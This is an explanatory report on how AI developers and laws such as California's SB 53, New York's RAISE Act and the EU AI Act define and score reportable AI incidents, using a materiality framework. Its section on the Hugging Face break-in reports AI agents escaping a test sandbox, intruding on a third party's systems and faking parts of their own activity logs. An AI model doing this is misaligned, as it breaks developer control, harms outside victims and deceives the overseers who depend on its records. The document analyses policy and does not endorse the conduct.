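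Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. It applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the statute sets no penalty for failing to do so.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal some near misses to the state. But the duty covers only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so LawAI warns that a company could limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

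### New York, Illinois and Congress

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a safety incident was originally wider. San Francisco Public Press reported that under the 2025 bill, an event was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's state senate sponsor said this could include events that had not yet led to harm, and the bill addressed models escaping or acting without a user's request. The legislature then repealed that text and adopted California's four categories almost word for word.

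New York gives developers less time to report than California does. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could delay the deadline by taking weeks to reach a formal conclusion. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

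Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach and also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to KPMG, its definition of an incident includes unauthorised access to weights that causes death or injury, the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model. The state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the law in consultation with the Attorney General. SB 315 also requires independent audits, which the other two states do not require.

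Congress has not set a national threshold. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted after the break-in at Hugging Face. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues report in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that Congress failed in 2025 to pass a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Some members of Congress want federal rules instead. Ro Khanna, who represents a California district and opposed the state's first AI safety bill, told Mission Local that a federal AI Safety Institute would be the better way to regulate.

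Agencies in California and New York may let developers follow a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter, though New York would still require a copy of each report. A federal law could also override SB 53 altogether, so developers cannot treat the current state definitions as permanent.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

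- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The child's death from a doubled dose would meet this definition, although medical-device law might govern how the company reported it. One death is enough, even if the developer never lost control of the system. A rights violation can also count when nobody is physically hurt, so an AI system that unlawfully rejected job applicants because of their ethnicity could cause a serious incident under EU law but not a critical safety incident under California law. But each item on the list requires an actual outcome, so the doubled dose that the nurse throws away would not meet the definition.

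The Act attaches two separate duties to this definition. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must report to the national authority that supervises the market. The European Commission's draft guidance on this duty, published in September 2025, treats harm as indirect when, for example, a doctor relies on an AI system's mistaken reading of a scan. The EU has since moved to postpone many of its rules for high-risk systems, so a provider should also check when the rules start to apply to it.

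Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of "serious incident" fits these models badly because the EU wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when it added rules for models after the release of ChatGPT. LawAI points out that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks.

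The Commission has tried to fill this gap by interpretation. Its guidelines for general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. They give cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights as examples, and the phrase "(self-)exfiltration" suggests that the model itself may do the copying. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has similar wording and requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach, even indirectly.

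Signing the Code is voluntary, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. But only the Commission enforces these rules on models, and it has said it will follow its guidelines, so a developer that ignored them would be taking a risk.

### How quickly, and to whom

The laws also differ in their deadlines and recipients:

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
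| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly summary without names, from 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No individual reports by default |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | No individual reports by default |
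| Code of Practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | No individual reports by default |

In California and New York, a developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

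None of these laws gives the public a right to read a developer's report. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws, and EU authorities must protect confidential information. California's legislature explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Agencies can share reports with other parts of government, and the AI Office can pass some information to American regulators. A developer can therefore meet every legal deadline without telling the public anything, and it still has to decide whether to publish its own account.

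### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face said the intrusion reached five customer datasets.

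The event looks like what the legislature had in mind when it passed SB 53. In the bill's findings, the legislature mentions AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and says that incident reports let the government respond if models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

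Most of the definition's text supports the state's position. OpenAI's agents evaded its control, but the event caused no known death or injury, and nobody has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the incident falls under the deception category. Outside investigators found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. The statute's exception appears only in this category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

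Someone arguing for a report would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk and that a frontier model was responsible. LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the unreleased model behind most of the break-in used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If it did not, then however dangerous its behaviour, SB 53 would not require a report about that model.

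European law gave a different result. According to LawAI, the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's literal definition of a serious incident but within the Commission's reading of it. OpenAI, which has signed the Code of Practice, reported the break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with uploads. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference.

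It was also unclear whether the Act applied, since it mainly governs models on the EU market and the unreleased model was not intended for sale. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model involved in the break-in, on 9 July while the incident was under way, and LawAI considers its involvement the more natural reason for a report. OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident if only the unreleased model had taken part.

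### Calls to change the law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had several ways to trigger a report. No agency or court ever applied SB 1047, so this remains his opinion. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

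Wiener had been more positive about SB 53 in July, when he told KQED that it was still a strong law but needed more work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES has until 2027 to produce its first summary.

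OpenAI also asked for a stronger law. In August, it requested that SB 53 be extended to frontier models still in training or under evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

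The word "could" would bring in some near misses, which is a real change from a law that mostly applies after death or injury. But OpenAI's definition is closely fitted to the Hugging Face case and may not suit later incidents. It would not cover a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring, since no third party would be involved. It would also exclude a model that gave a user dangerous help with a weapon.

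California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency, with advice from Cal OES, to recommend amendments, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the break-in. New York and Illinois will start applying definitions similar to California's current one in January 2027 unless they change theirs first.

### California's lawsuit

OpenAI was sued even though it had no reporting duty. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states demanded answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.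 The state calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

The reported claims rest on older and more general laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

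OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

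One allegation in the complaint bears directly on materiality. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the company's choices or outside events determined which incidents became public, and more than 50 did not. KQED found no law in force that required developers to disclose such events publicly, so the gap alone does not show that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, though it illustrates how many decisions a statutory threshold can leave to a developer.

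Those decisions can have legal consequences. Kumayama and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, warned in 2025 that general laws such as California's False Advertising Law may still apply to what developers publish about safety, even though SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that publishes some of its incidents should therefore be able to explain why it left out the others. A written materiality procedure would help, as long as the developer followed it.

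### What a fixed line gains and what it misses

A fixed statutory threshold, such as a death, gives developers and prosecutors certainty because both can usually find out whether it has been met. Staff can also learn the list of reportable events in advance, instead of debating what "significant" means during an incident.

A fixed threshold is also easier to enforce. Since GRI lets each company choose its own threshold, an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had set it too high. Under SB 53, a large developer must report an incident in which it loses control of a frontier model and someone is injured as a result. It cannot avoid reporting by arguing that the injury was small compared with its other impacts, or that nobody it consulted had mentioned the risk. If it doesn't report the incident, the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

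The Hugging Face case shows the drawback of drawing that line at death, injury or enormous damage. The break-in gave warning of what the models could do, before anyone was hurt. SB 53 would have required a report if the agents had injured one person, though their abilities and OpenAI's failure to contain them would have been the same. By LawAI's reading, the law often won't require a report when a foreign state steals model weights, for the same reason.

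People learned about the break-in anyway, partly by luck. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, several days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have sent its report to Cal OES in confidence, so the public would have learned less from that report than it did from the two companies' announcements.

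A reporting rule can be clear without waiting for harm. LawAI recommends that California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, someone steals unreleased weights, or an incident damages critical infrastructure. Developers can observe all of these events, so the rule would be about as clear as one based on injuries. It would also have covered the break-in. The rule would need a duty to look for incidents, which LawAI also proposes, because otherwise a developer with poor monitoring would have less to report.

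Even a longer list will miss events that nobody predicted. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES add categories by regulation, and requiring developers to report near misses and any other incident that, in their own opinion, "bears materially on public safety, public health, or national security". That last clause would give a developer's materiality judgement legal force without letting it override the list. But the state would struggle to prove what a company's opinion had been unless the company had to assess each incident by a set method and record its reasons.

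## Scoring how serious an incident is

A developer applying GRI's third step to an incident would judge the harm it caused (an actual impact) by severity, and the harm the same failure could still cause (a potential impact) by severity and likelihood. GRI accepts that some of these judgements will be subjective, and recommends that companies document them and the evidence they used.

### The three parts of severity

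GRI divides severity into three parts. The right-hand column translates them for AI.

| Part | What GRI means by it | What a developer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave the impact is | How badly did the incident hurt the people it reached? Did it break a law or violate a human right? |
| Scope | How widespread the impact is | How many people, organisations or computer systems did it reach? |
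| Irremediable character | How hard it is to counteract the harm or make it good | Can anyone put the victims back where they were before? |

The scale of a harm depends on context. A company that draws water from a dry region does more serious harm than one that draws the same amount where water is plentiful, and a doubled dose is more serious for a small child than for an adult. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that existing severity scales don't adjust for who the victims are. They recommend adding this adjustment, for example when a sexual deepfake shows a child or when a chatbot reinforces the delusions of a user with psychosis.

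EFRAG's *IG1*, its guidance on the 2023 version of the ESRS, adds that companies should assess severity from the perspective of the people affected. A $5,000 loss is trivial to a large developer but could make a user lose their home.

Irremediable character, or how hard a harm is to undo, needs the most adapting to fit AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues break it into four stages: containing the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the technical damage, and repairing the damage to society. A developer can often restore a deleted database from a backup, but it cannot recall a model's weights once outsiders have copied them.

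### Combining the scores

GRI states that any one of the three parts can make an impact severe. This makes sense because a low score on one part doesn't offset a high score on another. For example, a fault that nearly kills a child is severe even if it affects only that child.

GRI doesn't require numerical scores, but a developer with many incidents to compare will probably want them, and the way it combines them can change the result. Suppose the hospital's dosing system gives one child twice the correct dose. The child nearly dies, then recovers with some lasting kidney damage. A developer might score the incident 5 out of 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 3 for irremediable character. The table compares it with two other invented incidents.

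| Incident | Scale | Scope | Irremediable character | Average | Product | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child nearly dies of an overdose | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| A chatbot leaks the home addresses of several thousand customers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| A fault garbles the layout of answers for tens of millions of users | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 5 |

If the developer averages the overdose's scores of 5, 1 and 3, the result is 3, which ties with the leak. If it multiplies the scores, the overdose ranks below the leak. Taking the highest score gives the overdose a 5, which fits GRI's text best because one grave feature is enough to make an incident severe.

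Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 5. Scores like these rank harms but don't measure the distance between them, so nobody knows whether the two steps are equal. Using the highest score avoids that assumption, but it requires treating a 5 for scope as equally serious to a 5 for scale.

That second assumption fails for the layout fault, which gets a 5 because it reached tens of millions of people, although it hardly bothered any of them. GRI says each part "can" make an impact severe, which leaves room for judgement. A developer could, for example, ignore the other two scores unless the scale score is at least 2. The layout fault would then score 1, and the overdose would still score 5.

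The rule for combining the three scores matters most for incidents that gravely harm a few people. GRI points out that graver and more widespread harms tend to be harder to undo. A disaster that kills thousands will therefore score high under any rule, but an incident that ruins one person's life may score high only if the developer uses the highest of the three scores.

GRI has companies rank their impacts against one another, so it warns them not to compare their greenhouse gas emissions with the world's total. That comparison might lead them to wrongly conclude that their emissions are insignificant. Likewise, a developer shouldn't dismiss ten thousand scam messages written with its model just because criminals send far more by other means.

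### How existing AI scales compare

Staff can score incidents consistently only if they agree on what deserves a 5. GRI doesn't define numerical levels, but some AI researchers have. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate the incidents in the AI Incident Database for ten kinds of harm. Mylius took the kinds of harm from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and added measurable criteria.

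MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* publishes severity ratings from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. MIT now lists 13 kinds of harm.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) adapted the scale for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The table gives their definitions for three of the ten kinds of harm.

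| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
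| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy |

On this scale, the child's overdose is a level 2 ("minor") incident. If the child had died, it would have been level 3. Under GRI's approach, either outcome could count as severe, because a life-threatening injury is grave no matter how few people it affects.

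The results differ because the AI scale combines how grave the harm is and how many people it affects in one score, and the number of people largely determines the upper levels. Irremediable character has no score of its own and appears mainly in the definitions for environmental damage, which distinguish reversible from irreversible harm. The scale suits a survey about risks to the whole world, but a developer that disclosed only level 4 and 5 incidents could leave out dozens of deaths. The money column also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion falls between levels 4 and 5.

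Gomez and colleagues found a different weakness when they tested their framework for international escalation on ten incidents. The framework's severity threshold is level 4. Two of the incidents reached level 3 for several kinds of harm but did not reach level 4 for any. One was the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 images an hour at its peak, and the other was psychological harm to chatbot users. The definitions did not cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well, and the scale had no way to combine scores across kinds of harm.

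Adding the scores together would not be a safe remedy, because Mylius does not treat the same level as equally bad for every kind of harm. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues place a permanent authoritarian takeover of the world at level 5 alongside a million deaths, but suggest it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats MIT's ratings as ordinal, meaning they show which harms are worse but not by how much.

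The ratings are also rough. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. On a five-point scale, an error of two points can turn a "severe" incident into a "minor" one.

A developer could still use the categories as a checklist, so that staff look for damage to privacy or democratic processes as well as injuries. It could then score each harm on GRI's three parts and use the highest result. People who suffered the harm may score it differently from the developer's staff, which is one reason to consult them.

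### Near misses as potential impacts

A near miss fits GRI's category of potential impacts. If a fault in an AI system doubles a drug dose and a nurse throws the dose away, the developer has almost no actual harm to score. But the same fault could double a dose at another hospital where nobody notices, and the developer can score that potential harm for severity and likelihood.

Many incidents need separate scores for actual and potential harm. In one case that Gomez and colleagues tested, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which give software access to accounts. The actual harm scored 2 to 3, but the score could have reached 4 to 5 if attackers had exploited the weakness. A developer that scored only the actual harm would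 rank such an event alongside routine data leaks.

To score a potential harm, the developer must decide what might have happened. Without a rule, it could imagine a disaster following from almost any fault or assume that someone would always have noticed in time. One workable rule, which goes beyond GRI's text, is to score the worst harm that would plausibly have followed if the person or safeguard that stopped the event had been absent. For the discarded dose, that is the death of a child rather than the poisoning of every patient in the country.

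The developer may also have fixed the fault before anyone scores the incident. A fix makes harm through that system less likely, but other companies' systems may have the same weakness. Gomez and colleagues therefore ask whether a near miss revealed a type of failure that affects other systems or countries. A developer could score the likelihood as it stood on the day of discovery and record the fix separately, so that a quick repair doesn't make the event look unimportant.

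### What a likelihood estimate can rest on

GRI lets companies express likelihood in words such as "very likely", as a probability, or as a frequency over a period of time. Frequency is often the most informative for AI because people use popular models so heavily that even improbable failures can happen many times a day. If a model handles 100 million conversations daily, a failure that occurs in one conversation in a million would happen about 100 times a day.

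The best evidence of likelihood is a record of how often the failure has happened in real use, including near misses. A developer can also try to reproduce the failure in tests, and can count how many safeguards failed and how many were left. The OECD (2026), in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, tells companies to review their test results and to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It also treats a customer's record of abuse as a sign that harm is more likely.

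Tests can show that a failure is rare, but not that it will never happen. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model used a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day at that rate. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when users keep finding new things to do with a model.

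Estimates are weakest for behaviour that nobody has seen before. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unmitigated?*, a study of large companies' AI disclosures, that many AI risks have not yet materialised, so there is no record of how often they occur. Where incidents have occurred, AI systems change so quickly that past frequency and severity are poor guides to future harm. An insurer can estimate next year's house fires from decades of claims, but a developer may replace its model before collecting a year of data.

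Researchers often turn to expert opinion instead. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts on how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. The average answer for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The researchers describe such figures as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies, and they warn that small changes to the definitions could have shifted the results. The figures also cover the whole world, so a developer could not use them to estimate how often a particular fault will recur in its own model.

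For a new kind of failure, a developer would do better to record a range and the evidence for it than a single percentage. If the entry reads "between once a month and once a day, from three cases in six weeks of logs", a reviewer can check the estimate against the logs.

### When a grave failure is unlikely

Under GRI, the severity of a potential harm to human rights takes precedence over its likelihood. In GRI's example, the operator of a nuclear power plant may prioritise potential loss of life from a natural disaster at the plant, even though other incidents are more likely. The example treats loss of life as a human rights impact, so the rule would also cover an AI failure that could kill people.

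Multiplying severity by likelihood is a common way to rank risks, but it can reverse the order given by GRI's rule. Suppose a developer discovers that its model in rare cases gives a user effective help with a chemical weapon, and scores this 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood. The model also often gives customers wrong information about refunds, which scores 2 for severity and 4 for likelihood. The products are 5 and 8, so the refund errors rank first, although GRI's rule would put the weapons failure first.

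The rule also makes weak estimates less damaging. The weapons failure stays at the top of the list even if the developer is wrong by a factor of ten about how often it occurs.

Applied too literally, though, the rule would rank any imaginable catastrophe above every real problem. GRI defines a potential impact as one that could occur, so a developer needs some reason to think the failure is possible. A near miss, such as a tester seeing the model give the dangerous answer, provides that reason.

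After a public consultation, GRI (2021) added that companies may also choose to give priority to severity when ranking impacts that do not involve human rights, such as environmental ones. EFRAG's guidance on the ESRS repeats the rule that severity takes priority for human rights impacts, and illustrates how a company might treat a very severe but very unlikely environmental impact as material.

The OECD gives companies more freedom. When an AI system poses one unlikely but very severe risk and another likely but less severe one, the OECD expects the developer to monitor both and have processes for responding to whichever it considers more significant at the time. A developer following that guidance could put the refund errors first if it could defend its reasons.

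### Benefits do not reduce the score

Under GRI's standard, a company cannot offset harm with benefits. GRI gives the example of a renewable energy project that brings electricity to communities that lack it but displaces indigenous people from their land without their consent. The company must address the displacement regardless of the project's benefits. EFRAG's guidance likewise prohibits companies from subtracting positive impacts from negative ones.

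Suppose the dosing system prevents 200 medication errors a year and causes one near-fatal overdose. The overdose keeps its severity score of 5. The same applies to the model that sometimes helps with chemical weapons, even if it also helps thousands of chemists with legitimate research. If developers could subtract benefits from the score, those with the most useful models could justify disclosing the least.

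The benefits still matter when a hospital decides whether to keep using the system. A doctor might reasonably accept one overdose in exchange for 200 fewer errors, but needs to know about the overdose to make that choice properly.

Offsetting is easy to confuse with working out what harm the system caused. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues asked whether to count harm in absolute terms or compare it with what would have happened without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover.

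GRI's rule does not settle how to make that comparison. If the child would have received the same doubled dose under the hospital's old paper charts, the developer could argue that its system made no difference in that case. But the developer could not reduce the score by pointing to other patients the system saved.

### Misuse and products built on a model

So far, the examples have assumed that the developer's own system did the harm. Often someone else is involved, such as a criminal who misuses a model or a company that builds a product on it. GRI distinguishes three degrees of involvement:

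- A company **causes** harm if its activities are enough to produce the harm on their own.
- It **contributes** to harm if it leads, helps or encourages someone else to cause it, or if its activities cause the harm in combination with those of others.
- It is **directly linked** to harm if it does neither, but a business relationship connects its products, services or operations to the harm.

Failing to act can also count as causing or contributing. The OECD excludes minor or trivial contributions, and it counts a company's customers and users as business relationships.

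The OECD illustrates these ideas with invented AI companies. One trains a model on its users' private data and fails to stop the model from leaking it, so the company causes the harm to their privacy. Another sells a system that monitors workers' messages and flags negative remarks. Its customer, which has reportedly been in trouble for illegal union busting, uses the flags to help decide whom to dismiss. The developer contributes to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to cause it, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer's history was a warning. If a university obtained the same system for a study and then used it to secretly monitor its own staff, the developer would not have substantially facilitated the harm.

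By the same reasoning, a developer would probably be directly linked to a fraud if a customer used its chatbot to write scam messages despite reasonable safeguards. It would more likely be contributing if it had known about the technique for months and done nothing. Labeling an incident "misuse" does not determine whether the developer contributed to it or was only directly linked. Allmendinger and colleagues counted an incident as misuse only if someone used the system contrary to its intended purpose. In the OECD's example, the employer used the monitoring system much as its developer intended, and the developer still contributed to the harm.

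Similar questions arise when a company builds a product on another developer's general-purpose model. Suppose a software company builds the hospital's dosing system this way. If the model miscalculates a dose and the software company has no check to catch the error, both companies contribute to the harm. If the software company disabled a safeguard that would have blocked the answer, the model's developer may be only directly linked to the harm. The companies would need to share their logs to tell these cases apart, so a developer may have to score an incident before it knows how it was involved.

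In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of the 24 risks. One expert disagreed in the case of discrimination, arguing that knife makers would end up making only blunt knives if society blamed them for stabbings.

A developer doesn't have to resolve that disagreement to score an incident, because the developer's degree of involvement doesn't affect severity. EFRAG states that harm a company is directly linked to is not necessarily less material than harm it caused. If fraudsters use a model to empty a thousand pensioners' bank accounts, the pensioners lose the same amount whether the developer contributed or was only directly linked. The degree of involvement does affect what the developer should do next. Under the OECD's guidance, a developer that contributed should stop contributing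 and help repair the damage, while one that was only directly linked should use its influence over the customer to prevent further harm.

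## Consulting the people affected

A developer can count failures in its logs, but the logs rarely show what happened to people afterwards. The nurse knows how many doubled doses she has thrown away, and the child's parents know whether the kidney damage lasted. GRI therefore tells companies to consult stakeholders both when identifying impacts and when judging how significant they are. Many companies also score stakeholders' concern and use the score to help decide what to report.

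### From a list of groups to a score

The company begins by listing the groups it affects. GRI's common categories include customers, employees, suppliers, investors, local communities and vulnerable groups. A company can make a separate list for each product, so an AI developer might have one for its coding assistant and another for a model that hospitals use.

A guide from the human rights non-profit Shift, *Stakeholder Engagement in the ESRS* (2023), distinguishes the people a company affects, such as communities and workers in its supply chain, from those who read its reports, such as investors and academics. Some groups, including employees and consumers, belong to both. A developer can learn from readers what information they want, but it needs the affected people to explain what an incident did to them.

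The company then collects opinions. *The reality of materiality*, from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), covers 428 assessments that its member companies published from 2017 to 2019 and interviews at 20 companies. In the 2019 reports, 30% of companies described using surveys, 21% interviews and 9% focus groups. Some also reused existing material, such as media coverage or notes from earlier meetings. Participants usually rank a list of topics or score each one for importance, often from 1 to 5.

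Participants complained to the companies that "importance" was too vague. People may give a topic a high score because it affects their own wellbeing, because they are experts in it, or because it has been in the news. An AI developer could get the same high score from a user who lost their savings to a deepfake scam and from someone who had only read about the scam. WBCSD suggests asking about the scale, scope and irreversibility of an impact instead. The developer could then ask the victim how much they lost and whether they got it back, and use the answers in its severity score.

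### How the weights change the result

A company can average the groups' answers to get one score per topic, and it may give some groups more weight than others. In an invented example, a developer's service went down for six hours, and a fault in its hiring tool wrongly rejected 4,000 job applicants. The developer asks three groups to rate their concern about each incident from 1 to 5.

| Group | Concern about the outage | Concern about the rejections |
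|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 5 | 2 |
| The developer's employees | 3 | 3 |
| Job applicants | 1 | 5 |

The developer treats an average of 3 or more as high. The next table shows the averages under three sets of weights.

| Weights for customers, employees and applicants | Outage | Rejections | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.0 | 3.3 | Both |
| 60%, 30%, 10% (favouring the group that brings in revenue) | 4.0 | 2.6 | Outage only |
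| 20%, 20%, 60% (favouring the most vulnerable group) | 2.2 | 4.0 | Rejections only |

With the revenue weights, for example, the rejections score 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.6. The ratings are the same in every row, but the developer can get any of three results by choosing the weights.

Several of WBCSD's interviewees said companies commonly give different groups' views different weights, although only 3% of the reports showed this. Companies often base the weights on each group's influence on their short-term financial performance. The interviewees defended this as a realistic picture of the pressure on the company, but WBCSD questions whether such weights belong in an assessment of effects on society. A developer that used them would in effect be reintroducing a financial test.

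Giving each group equal weight doesn't solve the problem either, because the ranking then depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer split its business customers into large and small firms with the same opinions, the outage would average 3.5 and the rejections 3.0, which reverses their order.

Averaging within a group causes a similar problem. If the developer surveyed 100 applicants, the ten whom the tool had wrongly rejected might answer 5 and the other 90 might answer 2. The group's score would be 2.3, and the developer could conclude that applicants were not very concerned.

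Academic methods are more elaborate but not necessarily better suited to incidents. Huq and Mohammadrezaei (2025), who reviewed 39 studies of materiality in sustainability reporting, describe a method that multiplies three numbers: the percentage of stakeholders concerned about an issue, how concerned they are, and the issue's effect on the company's strategic communication. The first number would lower the score of an incident that gravely harmed one child. The third, labelled "severity", measures a consequence for the company, not the child. Huq and Mohammadrezaei also found that researchers had developed the vast majority of materiality measures without engaging stakeholders.

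### The materiality matrix

Companies often plot the results on the materiality matrix that GRI later dropped. The vertical axis shows influence on stakeholders and the horizontal axis shows the significance of impacts, so topics in the top right corner score high on both.

If the developer scores the outage at 2 for impact and the rejections at 4, and keeps 3 as the threshold on both axes, which incidents it reports depends on how it reads the chart. With the revenue weights, both incidents would have qualified under GRI's older wording, the outage through concern and the rejections through impact. But WBCSD found that most companies select only topics that score high on both axes. A developer that did the same would report neither incident, because the outage scores too low on impact and the rejections too low on concern. Under GRI's current rule, which counts only impact, the rejections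 rank above the outage whatever the weights.

Companies have also changed what the axes measure. *Rise and Fall of the Materiality Matrix* cites research on companies that relabelled GRI's horizontal axis with terms such as "success to the organisation". In WBCSD's sample, the most common matrix paired stakeholders' views with effects on the business, and only 7.5% of assessments specifically mentioned the company's impact on society. On such a matrix, the wrongful rejections might sit near the left edge, indicating little effect on the business, unless the applicants sued.

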